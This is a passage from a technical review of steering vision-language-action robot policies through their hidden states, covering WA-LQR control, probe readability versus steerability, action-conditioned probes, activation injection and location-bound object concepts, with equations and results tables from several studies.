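Hong, Skifstad and colleagues apply control theory to world action models, which predict future images as well as actions. Their *Steering Robustness into World Action Models via Mechanistic Interpretability and Optimal Control* (2026) introduces WA-LQR, a controller meant to keep a robot working when the camera has moved, the gripper starts in an unusual place or the images are noisy. Like Buurmeijer and colleagues' controller, WA-LQR corrects a reading of the model's hidden states during computation. It does not receive measurements of the robot's physical error.

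The difference is that WA-LQR plans across layers instead of correcting each one separately. Hong and colleagues use a linear model to approximate how a push at one layer affects the next:

zₗ₊₁ ≈ Aₗzₗ + Bₗuₗ

Here, zₗ is the hidden state's deviation from its target at layer l, uₗ is the added push, and the matrices Aₗ and Bₗ come from the derivatives of the layer's computation. The full hidden state is too large for this calculation, so the method reduces it to 64 dimensions that capture how the disturbance changes the model's activations. In tests with small random changes to the hidden states, the linear model closely predicted the next layer's reduced state.

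To set the target, they compare hidden states from clean and noisy images, or from successful and failed rollouts. The average difference gives a direction, and the target is a chosen strength along it. The controller then minimises

Σ (zₗᵀQₗzₗ + uₗᵀRₗuₗ) + z_LᵀQ_L z_L

over all layers, where Q penalises deviations from the target and R penalises large pushes. This is a linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), a standard problem whose solution is uₗ = −Kₗzₗ. The program computes the gains Kₗ in advance, working backwards from the last layer.

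For example, suppose there is one dimension and one layer, and a push u changes the deviation from z to z + u. If the cost is 4(z + u)² + u², the best push is u = −0.8z, which removes 80% of the deviation. Raising the penalty on the push from 1 to 4 lowers this to 50%. Buurmeijer and colleagues' formula instead always moves the reading all the way to the target range, however large a push that takes.

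World action models turn noise into an action over several passes, and WA-LQR solves a separate problem for each pass. It also raises R on a preset schedule from one action chunk to the next, so the steering weakens as the robot moves.

Hong and colleagues tested three models on simulated LIBERO tasks, with 20 to 30 rollouts per task in nearly every case. The fixed method adds the same contrast vector every time. Average success rates were:

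| Model and disturbance | Unsteered | Fixed vector | WA-LQR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos-Policy, camera angle | 46.0% | 49.3% | 59.3% |
| Cosmos-Policy, gripper position | 61.3% | 63.3% | 72.7% |
| Cosmos-Policy, image noise | 26.7% | 67.3% | 58.7% |
| DiT4DiT, gripper position | 65.7% | 65.8% | 71.7% |
| DiT4DiT, image noise | 15.6% | 43.3% | 48.9% |
| LingBot-VA, camera angle | 48.0% | 41.0% | 51.0% |
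| LingBot-VA, gripper position | 72.0% | 72.0% | 75.0% |
| LingBot-VA, image noise | 59.0% | 38.0% | 56.0% |

WA-LQR beat the fixed vector in seven of the eight comparisons, though several of the differences are small enough to be due to chance. The fixed vector produced the largest improvement over no steering, 41 percentage points for Cosmos-Policy with noisy images. Neither method helped LingBot-VA much, but the fixed vector noticeably worsened its performance with noisy images, while WA-LQR mostly avoided this.

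The fixed vector's best result also depended on choosing its strength precisely. With noisy images, Cosmos-Policy succeeded in 67.4% of rollouts at a strength of 0.1, in 32.6% at 0.15 and in none at 0.2. An adaptive controller such as WA-LQR should be less sensitive to this choice. But Hong and colleagues also searched for good WA-LQR settings, and they don't report how its success rate varied across them.

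A direction computed on one task worked on only some of the other tasks. Hong and colleagues grouped tasks whose hidden states responded similarly to a disturbance, but they know of no way to predict these groups without analysing each setting.

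## Why a feature that can be read cannot always be steered

Two toy models show that a feature can be readable but not steerable, or the reverse. In the first, the hidden state consists of x₁, the commanded vertical movement, and x₂, the gripper's current height. A probe with weights W = (0, 1) reads the height perfectly, but adding a multiple of W to the hidden state changes only x₂, so the robot's movement stays the same. Buurmeijer and colleagues' controller would always bring the probe's reading into the target range without affecting the arm.

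In the second model, a constant vector reliably steers the commanded movement, although no linear probe can read it. The movement is the product x₁x₂, where x₁ and x₂ vary independently and symmetrically between −1 and 1. The covariance of the product with x₁ is the average of x₁²x₂, which is zero because x₂ averages zero whatever x₁ is. The covariance with x₂ is zero for the same reason, so the best linear probe gives both numbers a weight of zero and has an R² of 0. Adding 3 to each number puts both between 2 and 4, so their product always lies between 4 and 16.

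The result depends on the allowed probes and inputs. A probe that could multiply x₁ and x₂ would read their product exactly. After the push, the product equals 9 + 3x₁ + 3x₂ + x₁x₂, which is mostly linear. If x₁ and x₂ were uniformly distributed, a linear probe fitted to the pushed states would have an R² of 0.98.

Control theory also treats observability and controllability as separate properties. A change of coordinates splits any linear system into up to four parts: one that is both controllable and observable, one that is only controllable, one that is only observable, and one that is neither. Buurmeijer and colleagues treat the two properties as independent too, but they still base their controller on a probe because, in language models, steering with a learned readout has worked better than adding directions found without one. That result holds on average and can fail for a particular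 feature. Task progress in π0.5 seems to be an example, since Bhardwaj and colleagues could read it accurately but could not steer with it.

A probe can also be accurate because it reads the surroundings instead of the feature. In *Natural State-Prediction Accuracy can Hide Weak Controlled Responsiveness in VLA Readouts*, Kim, Son and colleagues (2026) probed two VLAs for the position of a drawer. The probes' error was only 4–6 mm on ordinary recordings, but when the researchers moved the drawer and kept the robot still, the readings changed by just 15–18% of the true distance. They did not find this combination of accurate readings and weak response for a loose mug, whose position the probes already read inaccurately on ordinary recordings.

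### Two tests of successful steering

Bhardwaj and colleagues prefer the term *steerability* to controllability, and they test it differently, by comparing the steered model's actions with those it would produce if the feature really had the new value. They object that feature-controllability only requires a change to spread through the network, not to affect behaviour. This objection does not apply to the revised definition, which requires the feature to be in its target range in the executed trajectory.

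The two tests can still give different results. Suppose an intervention raises the reading of the gripper's present height by 10 cm. Buurmeijer and colleagues would count this as a success if the gripper then moved up, while Bhardwaj and colleagues would count it as a success if the robot behaved as though its gripper were already 10 cm higher, which often means moving down. For example, a policy that always commands half of the remaining distance to a target height would command a position 5 cm lower. The intervention would then pass Bhardwaj and colleagues' test but fail Buurmeijer and colleagues' test.

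A probe's weights may also be a poor steering direction for a mathematical reason. A weight vector converts hidden states into readings, but adding it to a hidden state treats it as a change in the hidden state. Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) call this a type mismatch in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*.

Rescaling a model's hidden states can change the effect of steering with a probe's weights, even when the probe's readings stay the same. Suppose an engineer makes the first coordinate of every hidden state ten times as large and adjusts the next layer so that the model behaves as before. A probe with weights (0.3, 0.4) now needs weights (0.03, 0.4) to give the same readings. Adding these new weights to a hidden state is equivalent to adding (0.003, 0.4) in the old units, which is a different direction from the original (0.3, 0.4).

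Park and colleagues avoid this in language models by measuring the size of a change by its effect on the output probabilities. In Gemma-3-4B, ordinary steering to change a verb such as "maintain" to "maintains" also made unrelated words such as "to" more likely, whereas their method moved probability directly from one verb form to the other. Their theory covers models that turn scores into probabilities with softmax, so it does not apply directly to robot movements.

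### Predicting a quantity after a candidate movement

Jeong and colleagues extend this geometric approach to robots by probing for the value a quantity would have after a given movement. Let ψ(x) be a quantity in the physical state x, such as a mug's height, and let F_u(x) be the state after the robot executes action chunk u. The propagated quantity is ψ(F_u(x)). If a mug is 3 cm above the table and a chunk would lift it by 5 cm, its propagated height is 8 cm. If the chunk would open the gripper instead, the propagated height might be 0.

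The probe predicts this value as λ(x)·γ(u), where λ(x) is the hidden state and the weights γ(u) depend on the chunk. In the toy model with a stored height x₂, a commanded movement u changes the height to x₂ + u. If the hidden state also includes a constant 1, the new height equals (x₁, x₂, 1)·(0, 1, u), so the last weight changes with the command.

A chunk of real commands is harder to summarise because their order matters. A cart that turns left and then drives forward ends up in a different place from one that drives first and turns afterwards. Jeong and colleagues therefore describe each chunk by its path signature, a list of numbers that records how much of each command the robot received and in what order. The first two levels are:

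- S(i) = ∫ uᵢ(t) dt, the total amount of command i
- S(i, j) = ∬ uᵢ(s) uⱼ(t) ds dt over all times s ≤ t, which measures how much of command i came before command j

For example, let command 1 be speed and command 2 be turning rate, each equal to 1 for one half-second and 0 for the other half-second. Both totals are 0.5, whichever command comes first. If the cart turns first, S(2, 1) is 0.25 and S(1, 2) is 0. If it drives first, the two values swap.

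Higher levels do the same for sequences of three or more commands. The signature is a useful description because if two command paths have the same signature, a system that starts in the same state ends in the same state under both. Chevyrev and Kormilitzin (2016) derive this for linear systems by repeated substitution in *A Primer on the Signature Method in Machine Learning*, and report that it also holds for nonlinear ones.

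### When a suitable probe exists

The first of Jeong and colleagues' two theorems says that a single representation can support accurate probes for several propagated quantities. It makes these assumptions:

- The physical state changes according to dx/dt = f₀(x) + Σ fᵢ(x)uᵢ(t), so the commands enter linearly.
- The functions f and the quantities ψ are analytic, meaning that a power series describes them exactly around each point.
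- The commands are bounded, and every resulting motion stays in a bounded region where repeated derivatives do not grow too fast.
- The chunk is short enough that q = (m + 1)MūH is below 1. Here m is the number of commands, M measures how fast the derivatives grow, ū is a bound on the commands and H is the duration.

Under these conditions, for any error tolerance there is a representation of finite length whose probe errors stay within that tolerance for every starting state in the region and every permitted chunk.

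The proof uses the Chen–Fliess series, the counterpart of a Taylor series for systems with inputs. Each term is a derivative at the current state multiplied by one number from the chunk's signature. The derivatives go into the representation λ(x) and the signature numbers into the weights γ(u), so the sum becomes the linear probe. Truncating the series at level N leaves an error of at most Cq^(N+1)/(1 − q), where C is a constant.

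This representation can become very long. If q is 0.5, stopping at level 2 guarantees an error below C/4, and stopping at level 5 guarantees an error below C/32. For a robot with seven commands, going from level 2 to level 5 increases the number of entries per quantity from 73 to 37,449.

The assumptions also exclude much of manipulation. When a gripper touches a mug, the forces on the mug change abruptly, which an analytic function cannot describe. The proof constructs the representation from the equations of motion, so experiments are needed to determine whether a trained VLA has a similar one.

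### When steering must raise the quantity

The second theorem is about a policy that chooses chunks at random, with probabilities of a particular form:

π(u) ∝ μ(u) exp(λ·S(u))

μ(u) is a fixed preference for each chunk, and the hidden state λ adjusts it by weighting each number in the signature. The theorem also assumes that the linear probe is exact. For a given state, the propagated quantity is then v·S(u), where the vector v comes from the probe and the hidden state.

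Adding αv to the hidden state multiplies each chunk's probability by exp(αψ(F_u(x))), after which all probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. Chunks that lead to a higher value become more likely. If J(α) is the expected value after steering, then

dJ/dα = Var[ψ(F_u(x))],

where the variance is taken over the steered policy's choice of chunk. A variance cannot be negative, so a stronger push never lowers the expected value.

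For example, suppose the policy lifts a mug either 10 cm or 20 cm, with equal probability. With heights in metres and α = 8, the higher lift becomes e^0.8 ≈ 2.2 times as likely as the lower one. Its probability rises to 69%, and the expected lift rises from 15 cm to 16.9 cm.

Among policies of this form that reach a given expected value, the steered policy is the closest to the original in Kullback–Leibler divergence. Buurmeijer and colleagues' controller also makes the smallest possible change, but it measures the change by the length of the vector it adds.

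The variance formula also implies that this kind of steering can change how often the policy chooses each chunk but cannot create new ones. A policy that lifts a bowl to nearly the same height every time would respond only weakly, and one that always chooses the same chunk would not respond at all. Jeong and colleagues present the formula for π(u) as a simplified model and do not claim it describes any particular VLA. A flow-matching policy such as π0 need not have this form.

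### A planar example that satisfies the theory

To check the mathematics, Jeong and colleagues built an example that satisfies it exactly. A simplified vehicle has a position (pₓ, p_y) and a heading θ, which change according to

dpₓ/dt = v, dp_y/dt = θv, dθ/dt = ω,

where v is the speed and ω the turning rate. The quantity to steer is the sideways position p_y. Its derivatives vanish beyond the second level, so the series ends there and gives the final position exactly:

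p_y + θS(1) + S(2, 1)

The vehicle keeps its starting sideways position, drifts in the direction it already faces, and moves farther sideways if it turns before driving.

The policy chooses among 671 chunks, each lasting one unit of time. In each chunk, the vehicle drives at a constant speed, turning one way for the first half and back for the second. The unsteered policy prefers chunks that end near a goal straight ahead. At steering strengths of 0, 4 and 8, the expected sideways position was 0.000, 0.134 and 0.255, and the slope of this curve matched the variance almost exactly.

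With stronger steering, the response levels off at 0.688, the largest sideways movement available. This maximum combines the highest speed, 1.25, with the fastest turn, 2.2 (1.25 × 2.2/4 = 0.6875). The example confirms the algebra but can't show whether a trained model behaves this way, because the example's designers gave the policy the required form.

### Reading two mugs in OpenVLA-OFT

Jeong and colleagues then tested OpenVLA-OFT in simulation on one LIBERO task, in which the robot puts a white mug on the left plate and a yellow-and-white mug on the right plate. This model produces eight actions at a time, each made up of seven numbers. A small network, the action head, computes them from the last layer's hidden states for 56 action tokens, one per number. The researchers reduced these hidden states to their main directions of variation before fitting linear probes.

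They recorded rollouts from 50 starting layouts and returned the simulator to 404 of the recorded states. From each state, they ran 32 candidate chunks, which were the policy's own choice and 31 smooth variations of it. They evaluated the probes on episodes left out of training.

The static probe read the mugs' present heights with an R² of about 0.96. Using the present height as the prediction for the height after the chunk gave much lower scores. Adding further terms improved them:

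| Prediction of height after the chunk | White mug | Yellow-and-white mug |
|---|---|---|
| Static probe only | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| Plus a linear term that ignores the chunk | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Plus a chunk effect that is the same in every state | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Plus a chunk effect that depends on the state | 0.95 | 0.96 |

The last row is the action-conditioned probe from the theory. Its advantage over the static probe is large, but about nine tenths of it comes from a term that doesn't use the candidate chunk. The hidden states lie just before the action head, so they already contain the movement the policy is about to make, and the candidates are variations of that movement. Taking the actual chunk into account still removes about a third of the remaining unexplained variance for the white mug and about half for the other.

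Jeong and colleagues conclude that the hidden state contains information about how an action will affect the objects. They base this on the difference between the last two rows and on similar results for horizontal movement. The same hand movement affects a mug differently depending on the state, and the probe captures some of this. But the probe could be capturing only whether the mug is in the gripper, since a held mug moves with the hand and a free one usually stays where it is.

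### Passing the direction back through the action head

To steer the robot, Jeong and colleagues kept the physical state fixed, changed the hidden state, reran the action head and simulated the resulting chunk. The action-conditioned probe estimates how the quantity depends on the chunk, but choosing a useful change to the hidden state also requires accounting for how the chunk depends on that state. They measured this second dependence by making small changes along 32 directions of the hidden state and rerunning the head each time.

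The chain rule combines the two parts into the direction Dᵀv, where v describes how the quantity depends on the chunk's signature and the matrix D describes how the signature depends on the hidden state. In the toy model with a stored height, raising the command raises the resulting height by the same amount, and the command depends only on x₁, so the direction is (1, 0). Steering along it moves the arm, while steering along the static probe's direction, (0, 1), does not.

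The table compares this direction with several others. Each number is the median change, in millimetres, from the strongest negative push to the strongest positive push over 20 states. No push exceeded 4% of the hidden state's length. "Probe alone" is the direction that raises the action-conditioned probe's prediction for an unchanged chunk, so it doesn't account for the action head. The simulator column shows the best local direction, found by simulating small changes.

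| Quantity | Simulator | Through the head | Probe alone | Static probe | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand height | 9.5 | 9.8 | 0.4 | −4.2 | 0.6 |
| White mug height | 12.9 | 12.9 | 2.1 | −2.2 | −0.6 |
| Yellow-and-white mug height | 11.6 | 11.2 | 5.5 | −2.1 | −1.0 |
| White mug towards its plate | 12.3 | 11.9 | 7.6 | −11.3 | −1.8 |
| Yellow-and-white mug towards its plate | 12.4 | 12.2 | 9.2 | 3.5 | −0.2 |
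| Hand towards white mug | 9.0 | 8.9 | 5.3 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Hand towards yellow-and-white mug | 9.4 | 9.3 | 1.7 | 2.9 | −0.4 |

The direction passed back through the head worked almost as well as the one from the simulator, and computing it required no simulation. It passed the test for raising the quantity monotonically in 138 of 140 states. The test required only a rank correlation of 0.8 across seven strengths, so a few neighbouring values could be out of order.

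Jeong and colleagues also chose favourable states, those in which the candidate chunks changed the quantity most. For the mugs' heights and their distances to the plates, at least half of the candidates had to change the quantity by more than 2 mm. This is a sensible way to test a direction, since steering can't lift a mug that the hand isn't touching, but the success rate doesn't apply to a whole rollout. Each test also covered only one chunk, or about 0.4 seconds.

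The static probe's direction lowered all three heights and moved the white mug away from its plate in all 20 states. Jeong and colleagues suggest that the policy may compensate for what it perceives, like the earlier example policy that moves down when its height reading goes up, but they did not test this.

Correlations in the data could also explain why a feature that can be read cannot always be steered. If a raised hand usually comes down next, the hidden states for "the hand is high" and "move down" will tend to occur together. A probe trained to read height may then partly detect the command to move down, and pushing the hidden state along the probe's direction would strengthen that command. This explanation seems at least as likely here, because only the small action head runs after the push.

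### Steering towards and away from each mug

In closed loop, Jeong and colleagues recomputed the direction before each new chunk and steered the hand towards or away from one mug. They doubled the maximum strength used in the single-chunk tests. After six chunks, or 2.4 seconds, the hand was this far from the chosen mug:

| Steering | Distance to white mug | Distance to yellow-and-white mug |
|---|---|---|
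| Away from the mug | 20 cm | 29.8 cm |
| None | 11.8 cm | 26.9 cm |
| Towards the mug | 9 cm | 24.1 cm |

The intervention shifted the robot's path by a few centimetres in the intended direction for both mugs, but the robot headed for the white mug throughout, even when the steering favoured the other one. Buurmeijer and colleagues, by contrast, changed which object the robot chose. The distances come from one held-out episode, so they illustrate the effect but don't show how reliable it is.

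### Why action probes worked in π0 and π0-FAST

These results are compatible with the graded responses that Buurmeijer and colleagues found when they pushed along probe directions in π0 and π0-FAST, because their probes read the commanded movement, while the static probes read where the hand and mugs were. A policy learns to reproduce the recorded commands, so a probe for those commands is more likely to find a direction that the model uses to produce its actions. In the toy model with a stored height, a probe for the command has weights of (1, 0), and adding those weights moves the arm.

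Buurmeijer and colleagues intervened in the vision-language part of their models, where later layers could still process the change, while Jeong and colleagues intervened on the last hidden state before the action head. The three models also generate actions in different ways. Neither study pushed along both a position probe and an action probe at the same layer of the same model, so it is unclear how much of the difference in results comes from the quantity probed alone.

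The other steering results fit the same explanation. Steering worked with the grasp and object probes, which predicted what the robot would do, and failed with the progress probe, which estimated how much of the task was already done. This suggests that probes for future behaviour are a better starting point for steering, though the evidence comes from a few studies with different models. Passing a direction through the action head could make a probe for a physical quantity useful even when the probe's own weights point the wrong way.

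### Limits of steering just before the action

Jeong and colleagues tested one task in simulation, using OpenVLA-OFT fine-tuned on the suite that includes that task. Their second theorem does not apply to this model, because it covers steering that changes how often a policy chooses each action chunk, and OpenVLA-OFT is deterministic, with only one chunk for each hidden state. The experiment supports the weaker claim that the probe and the action head together provide a good local direction.

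Changing the hidden state just before the action head also avoids much of the difficulty of steering a VLA, because no later transformer layer can cancel or fail to use the change. This is almost the same as changing the actions themselves. The action-conditioned probe estimates how each action chunk affects the quantity, so one could use it to adjust the chunk directly instead of the hidden state. Steering through the head might keep the movement closer to what the policy normally produces, but the study doesn't compare the two methods.

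Using the method earlier in a network would require derivatives through all the remaining layers and, in π0.5, through every step of the action expert. In the original OpenVLA, a small push often leaves the chosen action token unchanged, in which case the derivative of the movement is zero.

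## Whether steering changes a concept or replays a learned movement

When Buurmeijer and colleagues steered a robot's choice of object, it took the banana instead of the fork in all 50 rollouts. The controller clearly influenced the choice, but the result doesn't show how. If the banana lay to the left of the fork in all the recorded data, a steering direction that selects "banana" would produce the same behaviour as one that selects "reach to the left".

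Suppose a hidden state has one coordinate for the object the robot will take (+1 for the banana, −1 for the fork) and another for the side it will reach to (+1 for left, −1 for right). If the banana is always on the left, the two coordinates are always equal, so ridge regression gives them equal weights of about (0.5, 0.5). Adding a multiple of this vector pushes the state towards both "banana" and "left". In the original layout, both pushes send the arm to the same place, so their effects can't be distinguished however many steered rollouts are run. Grant and colleagues raise this objection to all methods that steer a single feature.

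Either the policy or the probe can learn to associate an object with a place during training. LIBERO's demonstrations keep many objects in nearly the same place, so a policy trained on them may have learned a location for each object's name. Buurmeijer and colleagues don't describe fine-tuning their policy on their own tabletop, so it probably had not learned a location for the banana there. But they fitted the probe to 50 rollouts of the same task, so the probe could have learned one.

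### Writing one task's hidden states into another

Grant and colleagues tried to separate concept from place by replacing far more than one feature. Their procedure, activation injection, works as follows:

1. Run task A successfully and save the hidden states at chosen layers at every time step.
2. Start task B, with its own scene and instruction.
3. At each time step, overwrite the hidden states at those layers with the ones saved at the same step of task A.
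4. Let the rest of the network compute the action, and compare the robot's motion with ordinary rollouts of both tasks.

They reasoned that if the saved states represent a concept such as "pick up the soup", the robot should look for the soup in the new scene, but if the states represent a path, the arm should follow that path whatever is on the table. In π0.5, they overwrote all 50 action tokens at the last two of the action expert's 18 layers.

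To compare the motions, let a be the action under injection, and let a_A and a_B be the actions in the ordinary rollouts. The score is

Δ = cos(a, a_A) − cos(a, a_B),

where the cosine is 1 for two actions in the same direction and 0 for two at right angles. A score between −0.05 and 0.05 counts as a tie. The override rate is the share of the remaining cases in which Δ is above 0.05, meaning that the motion is closer to task A.

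Dropping ties can change the result a lot. If 60 of 100 cases are ties, 39 favour task A and one favours task B, the override rate is 97.5%, although only 39% of all cases clearly favour task A. Grant and colleagues therefore also report a rate that keeps every case and counts any Δ above zero as an override:

| Model | Episodes | Override rate, ties dropped | Override rate, all cases | Success at task B |
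|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 1,968 | 99.6% | 99.6% | 2.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 1,079 | 96.4% | 77.9% | 5.0% |
| X-VLA | 3,150 | 99.8% | 39.5% | 0% |
| SmolVLA | 720 | 52.1% | 52.1% | 0% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 270 | 57.0% | not given | 0% |

For GR00T N1.5, they give an all-cases rate only for a different measure, the velocity of the hand, and it is 6.7%.

The rates for SmolVLA and GR00T N1.5 are close to what a random disturbance would produce. When Grant and colleagues injected random vectors of the same length into π0.5, the motion was closer to task A in 45.5% of 200 episodes. SmolVLA's 52.1% is the average of 78.6% for injection into its action expert, which sent the arm to the wrong places, and 25.6% for injection into its vision-language part, which mostly made the arm stall.

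A high override rate doesn't require a faithful replay, either. On one LIBERO suite, shuffling the saved time steps of task A lowered π0.5's rate only from 100% to 87%, so a general tendency to move in the right direction is enough to score well. A stricter measure compares the shapes of whole paths. By this measure, the π0.5 arm's path was closer to task A in 87% of 338 episodes, but in only 11 of 24 on the long tasks. Grant and colleagues attribute the lower figure to injected rollouts that ended early.

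### Moved objects on a UR10e arm

The hardware trials used π0.5 on a UR10e industrial arm. Grant and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 335 demonstrations of seven tabletop tasks, and without injection it succeeded in 76% of 210 rollouts. They then swapped hidden states between two of the tasks: putting a plush toy in a bowl and stacking a grey block on a blue one.

When the block task's states were injected while the instruction still asked for the toy, the robot switched to stacking blocks in all 26 rollouts. When the toy task's states were injected while the instruction asked for blocks, it switched to the toy in 18 of 26. In the other eight, the arm also reached for the toy first but turned to something else after failing to grasp the soft fabric. The robot never did the task it wasn't asked to do in 49 rollouts without injection, and did so once in 48 rollouts with random vectors of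 the same length.

The researchers next moved the object 10–15 cm from where it had been during recording. In all 50 rollouts with injection, the arm went to the recorded position, closed its gripper and released there, even when the spot was empty. When they had swapped two blocks, the arm stacked them smoothly in the wrong order. Without injection, the same policy reached the moved object.

Grant and colleagues conclude that these models have learned "coordinate-bound motor programs", movements tied to fixed positions in the workspace. (They note that the positions could instead be relative to the scene, since they never shifted the whole scene at once.)

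### Why π0.5 could hardly have done anything else

The injection experiment is weak evidence for this conclusion, because overwriting the action expert's last layer already determines the movement. Each of the ten steps that turn noise into an action chunk follows a direction computed from the last layer's output. If that output is a recording, the directions are recordings too, and together they add up to A − ε_A, where A is the chunk recorded in task A and ε_A is the noise it started from. Starting from new noise ε_B then produces

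A + ε_B − ε_A,

and starting from the old noise produces exactly A. Grant and colleagues confirmed this exact match in simulation and reused the old noise on the real arm.

The new camera images therefore have no influence on the commands during the injection. The experiment amounts to playing back recorded commands, so even a policy with a perfect concept of a plush toy would have closed its gripper on air. The uninjected arm is more informative because it reached the moved object, which means the policy was using the images to find it.

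Two other results that Grant and colleagues cite in support have the same weakness. Override stayed at 54 of 54 whether they fine-tuned π0.5 on 168, 512 or 1,693 demonstrations, so they conclude that a shortage of data doesn't cause the binding to coordinates. But replacing the last layer would override a policy trained on any amount of data. The random-vector control shows that the content of the injected states matters, but at the last layer that content is the movement itself.

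They also tried mixing the saved states with the current ones. The motion was closer to task A in 4 of 35 episodes at a strength of 0.25 and in 34 of 35 at 0.5. These nominal strengths are misleading because they mixed at two successive layers. If the second mixing acts on the result of the first, a strength of α gives the saved states a share of roughly 1 − (1 − α)², which is 44% at 0.25 and 75% at 0.5. A simple weighted average of the two movements would then also switch from one task to the other in about the same range.

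In SmolVLA, the injection replaced only what each layer's feed-forward network added to the hidden state, which left part of the computation for the current scene intact. SmolVLA's low override rate may therefore reflect a weaker intervention as well as a different architecture.

We can conclude even less from the results about a linear intervention like Buurmeijer and colleagues'. Overwriting 50 tokens with 1,024 numbers each replaces 51,200 numbers per layer, more than enough to specify 50 actions. The linear controller only sets how much of a fixed direction to add. That one number can't encode the coordinates of a path, so the policy still has to compute the movement from the current images.

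A smaller replacement in π0.5 supports this distinction. Grant and colleagues overwrote only the 20 of each token's 1,024 numbers that best distinguished one task from another. Full replacement had reduced success at task B to zero in four of five task pairs. When only these 20 numbers were replaced, success at task B was 100% in three pairs and 67% in another. The numbers that identify a task at the last layer don't seem to be the ones that control the arm's movement.

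### Readable instructions with limited influence

Grant and colleagues also fitted linear probes for each dimension of the action, with R² values of 0.97 to 0.98. To test whether the policy needs what the probes read, they removed the probe's direction w from the hidden state h:

h′ = h − (w·h/‖w‖²)w.

Removing the probe's directions is the same as using Buurmeijer and colleagues' controller to hold the probe's reading constant. The original probe's R² then falls to about zero by construction, though a newly fitted probe might still recover the action from other coordinates that vary with it. The rollouts failed, so the policy seems to rely on those directions. But Grant and colleagues don't report removing random directions for comparison, and a robot whose command signals are frozen would fail whether it was acting on a concept or on a memorised position.

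Other probes identified the type of instruction (correct, empty, negated and so on) with more than 99% accuracy in the late layers of every model that takes language. This is not surprising, since the instructions contain different words. How much they influence behaviour depends on whether the scene already reveals the task. These are π0.5's success rates over 500 rollouts per cell, though each task used only one starting layout:

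| LIBERO suite | Correct instruction | Empty instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Object | 91.0% | 31.6% |
| Goal | 92.6% | 5.8% |
| Spatial | 91.0% | 55.0% |
| Long | 86.4% | 56.6% |

All ten tasks in LIBERO-Goal share one scene, so the images can't show which task the user wants. In LIBERO-Object, the arrangement of objects more often reveals the task. *Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found the same pattern in π0. With every instruction replaced by a generic command such as "do something", the robot still succeeded in 43.4% of LIBERO-Object rollouts but only 2.2% of LIBERO-Goal rollouts.

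The models also differ. Without an instruction, OpenVLA-OFT still completed 96% of LIBERO-Object rollouts, while SmolVLA completed none. In an earlier version of their paper, which covered three models, Grant and colleagues claimed that vision "completely dominates language" and that empty instructions did not reduce success. They now claim only that, in four of five models, language matters less than vision when the scene makes the goal clear.

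A model can also follow an instruction without understanding it. When told not to do a task, π0.5 did it anyway in 29 of 30 rollouts. This may only mean that it never learned what "do not" means from its demonstrations.

### Steering the goal in the vision-language part

Another experiment by Grant and colleagues is much closer to ordinary steering. They replaced the instruction with meaningless filler words, then added a single direction to the instruction tokens at one early layer of π0.5's vision-language part. The direction was the average difference between the hidden states for the true instruction and the filler. The policy still had to process the scene and plan its own movement. It completed the chosen task in 113 of 150 rollouts, compared with 12 with the filler alone, 6 with a random direction of the same length added, and 139 with the true instruction.

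A single direction can therefore determine which task π0.5 does. Grant and colleagues computed and tested it in the same scene, so the experiment still can't show whether the direction identifies an object or a place.

### Mixing two tasks in π0

*VLAs are Confined yet Capable of Generalizing to Novel Instructions* (Li, 2025) provides more direct evidence, because the objects moved while the policy could still respond to the images. For each LIBERO task, Li ran π0 on 20 demonstrations and averaged the hidden states of the instruction tokens at every layer to get T, which he calls the task's *text latent*. Adding T to the hidden states under a blank instruction raised success from 16–28% to 81–94%, depending on the suite, so T contains most of the task information the policy needs.

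He then combined two tasks. For example, π0 had learned to put the cream cheese in the bowl and to put the bowl on top of the cabinet, and the new task was to put the cream cheese on top of the cabinet. At each step, his method adds

(1 − 2α)(T₁ − T₂),

where α rises from 0 to 1 during the rollout. The intervention starts by favouring the first task, has no effect halfway through and ends by favouring the second. On 20 recombined tasks, with ten rollouts each, it raised success from 9% to 83%. Simply switching from one task's instruction to the other's halfway through reached 69%, so much of the gain comes from presenting the tasks one after the other.

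Li found that these apparently reusable concepts were largely locations. In one test, he put a carton of orange juice where the wine bottle had stood in training and moved the bottle to another familiar spot within reach. Given the text latent and word embeddings for moving the wine bottle, the robot picked up the juice. Across four such tasks, π0 succeeded in 85% of rollouts by reaching for the place where the named object had stood in training.

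The same held for destinations. Given the text latent for placing something on the stove, the model put objects into a basket that stood where the stove had been. Li also moved the target objects in LIBERO-Object to places where no target had stood during training, and the VLAs π0, π0-FAST, OpenVLA-OFT and UniVLA all had a success rate of zero.

Unlike Grant and colleagues' injection, Li's intervention lets the policy respond to the current scene. It shows that adding vectors to the hidden states can select a memorised location even if the vectors don't contain a path. π0 learned the link between object and location in training, so even a perfect "wine bottle" direction would send the arm to the wrong place.

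### Evidence that π0.5 can follow a moved object

π0.5 is a better case for steering a concept than π0. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, swapped the requested object with another one in five LIBERO-Object tasks, left the instruction unchanged and recorded where the gripper first closed. Five of the six models they tested went almost exclusively to the object's old place. π0.5 usually did too, but it reached the moved object in 42 of 200 rollouts.

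In π0.5, attention from the tokens for an object's name to the image followed the object to its new place, where it was 6.4 times the image average. In π0 and π0-FAST, it stayed near the average. The difference already existed before fine-tuning on LIBERO, so it probably comes from π0.5's earlier robot training.

Zhang and colleagues then blocked two routes by which an instruction can influence the action. The action tokens can draw on the instruction directly, or they can draw on image tokens that have themselves drawn on the instruction. The researchers no longer counted rollouts in which the object's new position was another task's familiar target, which left 29 successes out of 200. Blocking the route through the image reduced these to 0, and blocking the direct route raised them to 64. In the original layout, π0.5 still reached the object in 199 of 200 rollouts with the direct route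 blocked.

π0.5 can both locate a named object in the image and recall where it used to be, and the two conflict when the object moves. Zhang and colleagues strengthened the image route and weakened the direct route without retraining the model. This raised the share of rollouts in which the robot reached the moved object from 22.0% to 52.6%, and task success from 16.6% to 40.8%.

Zhang and colleagues' results also seem to contradict Grant and colleagues' finding that changing the object's name had no significant effect on where π0.5's hand ended up. When asked for a different object in an unchanged scene, π0.5 usually went to that object's old place. The choice of measurement may explain the discrepancy, at least for LIBERO-Object. Every task there ends at the basket, so the hand's final position is weak evidence of which object it reached for first.

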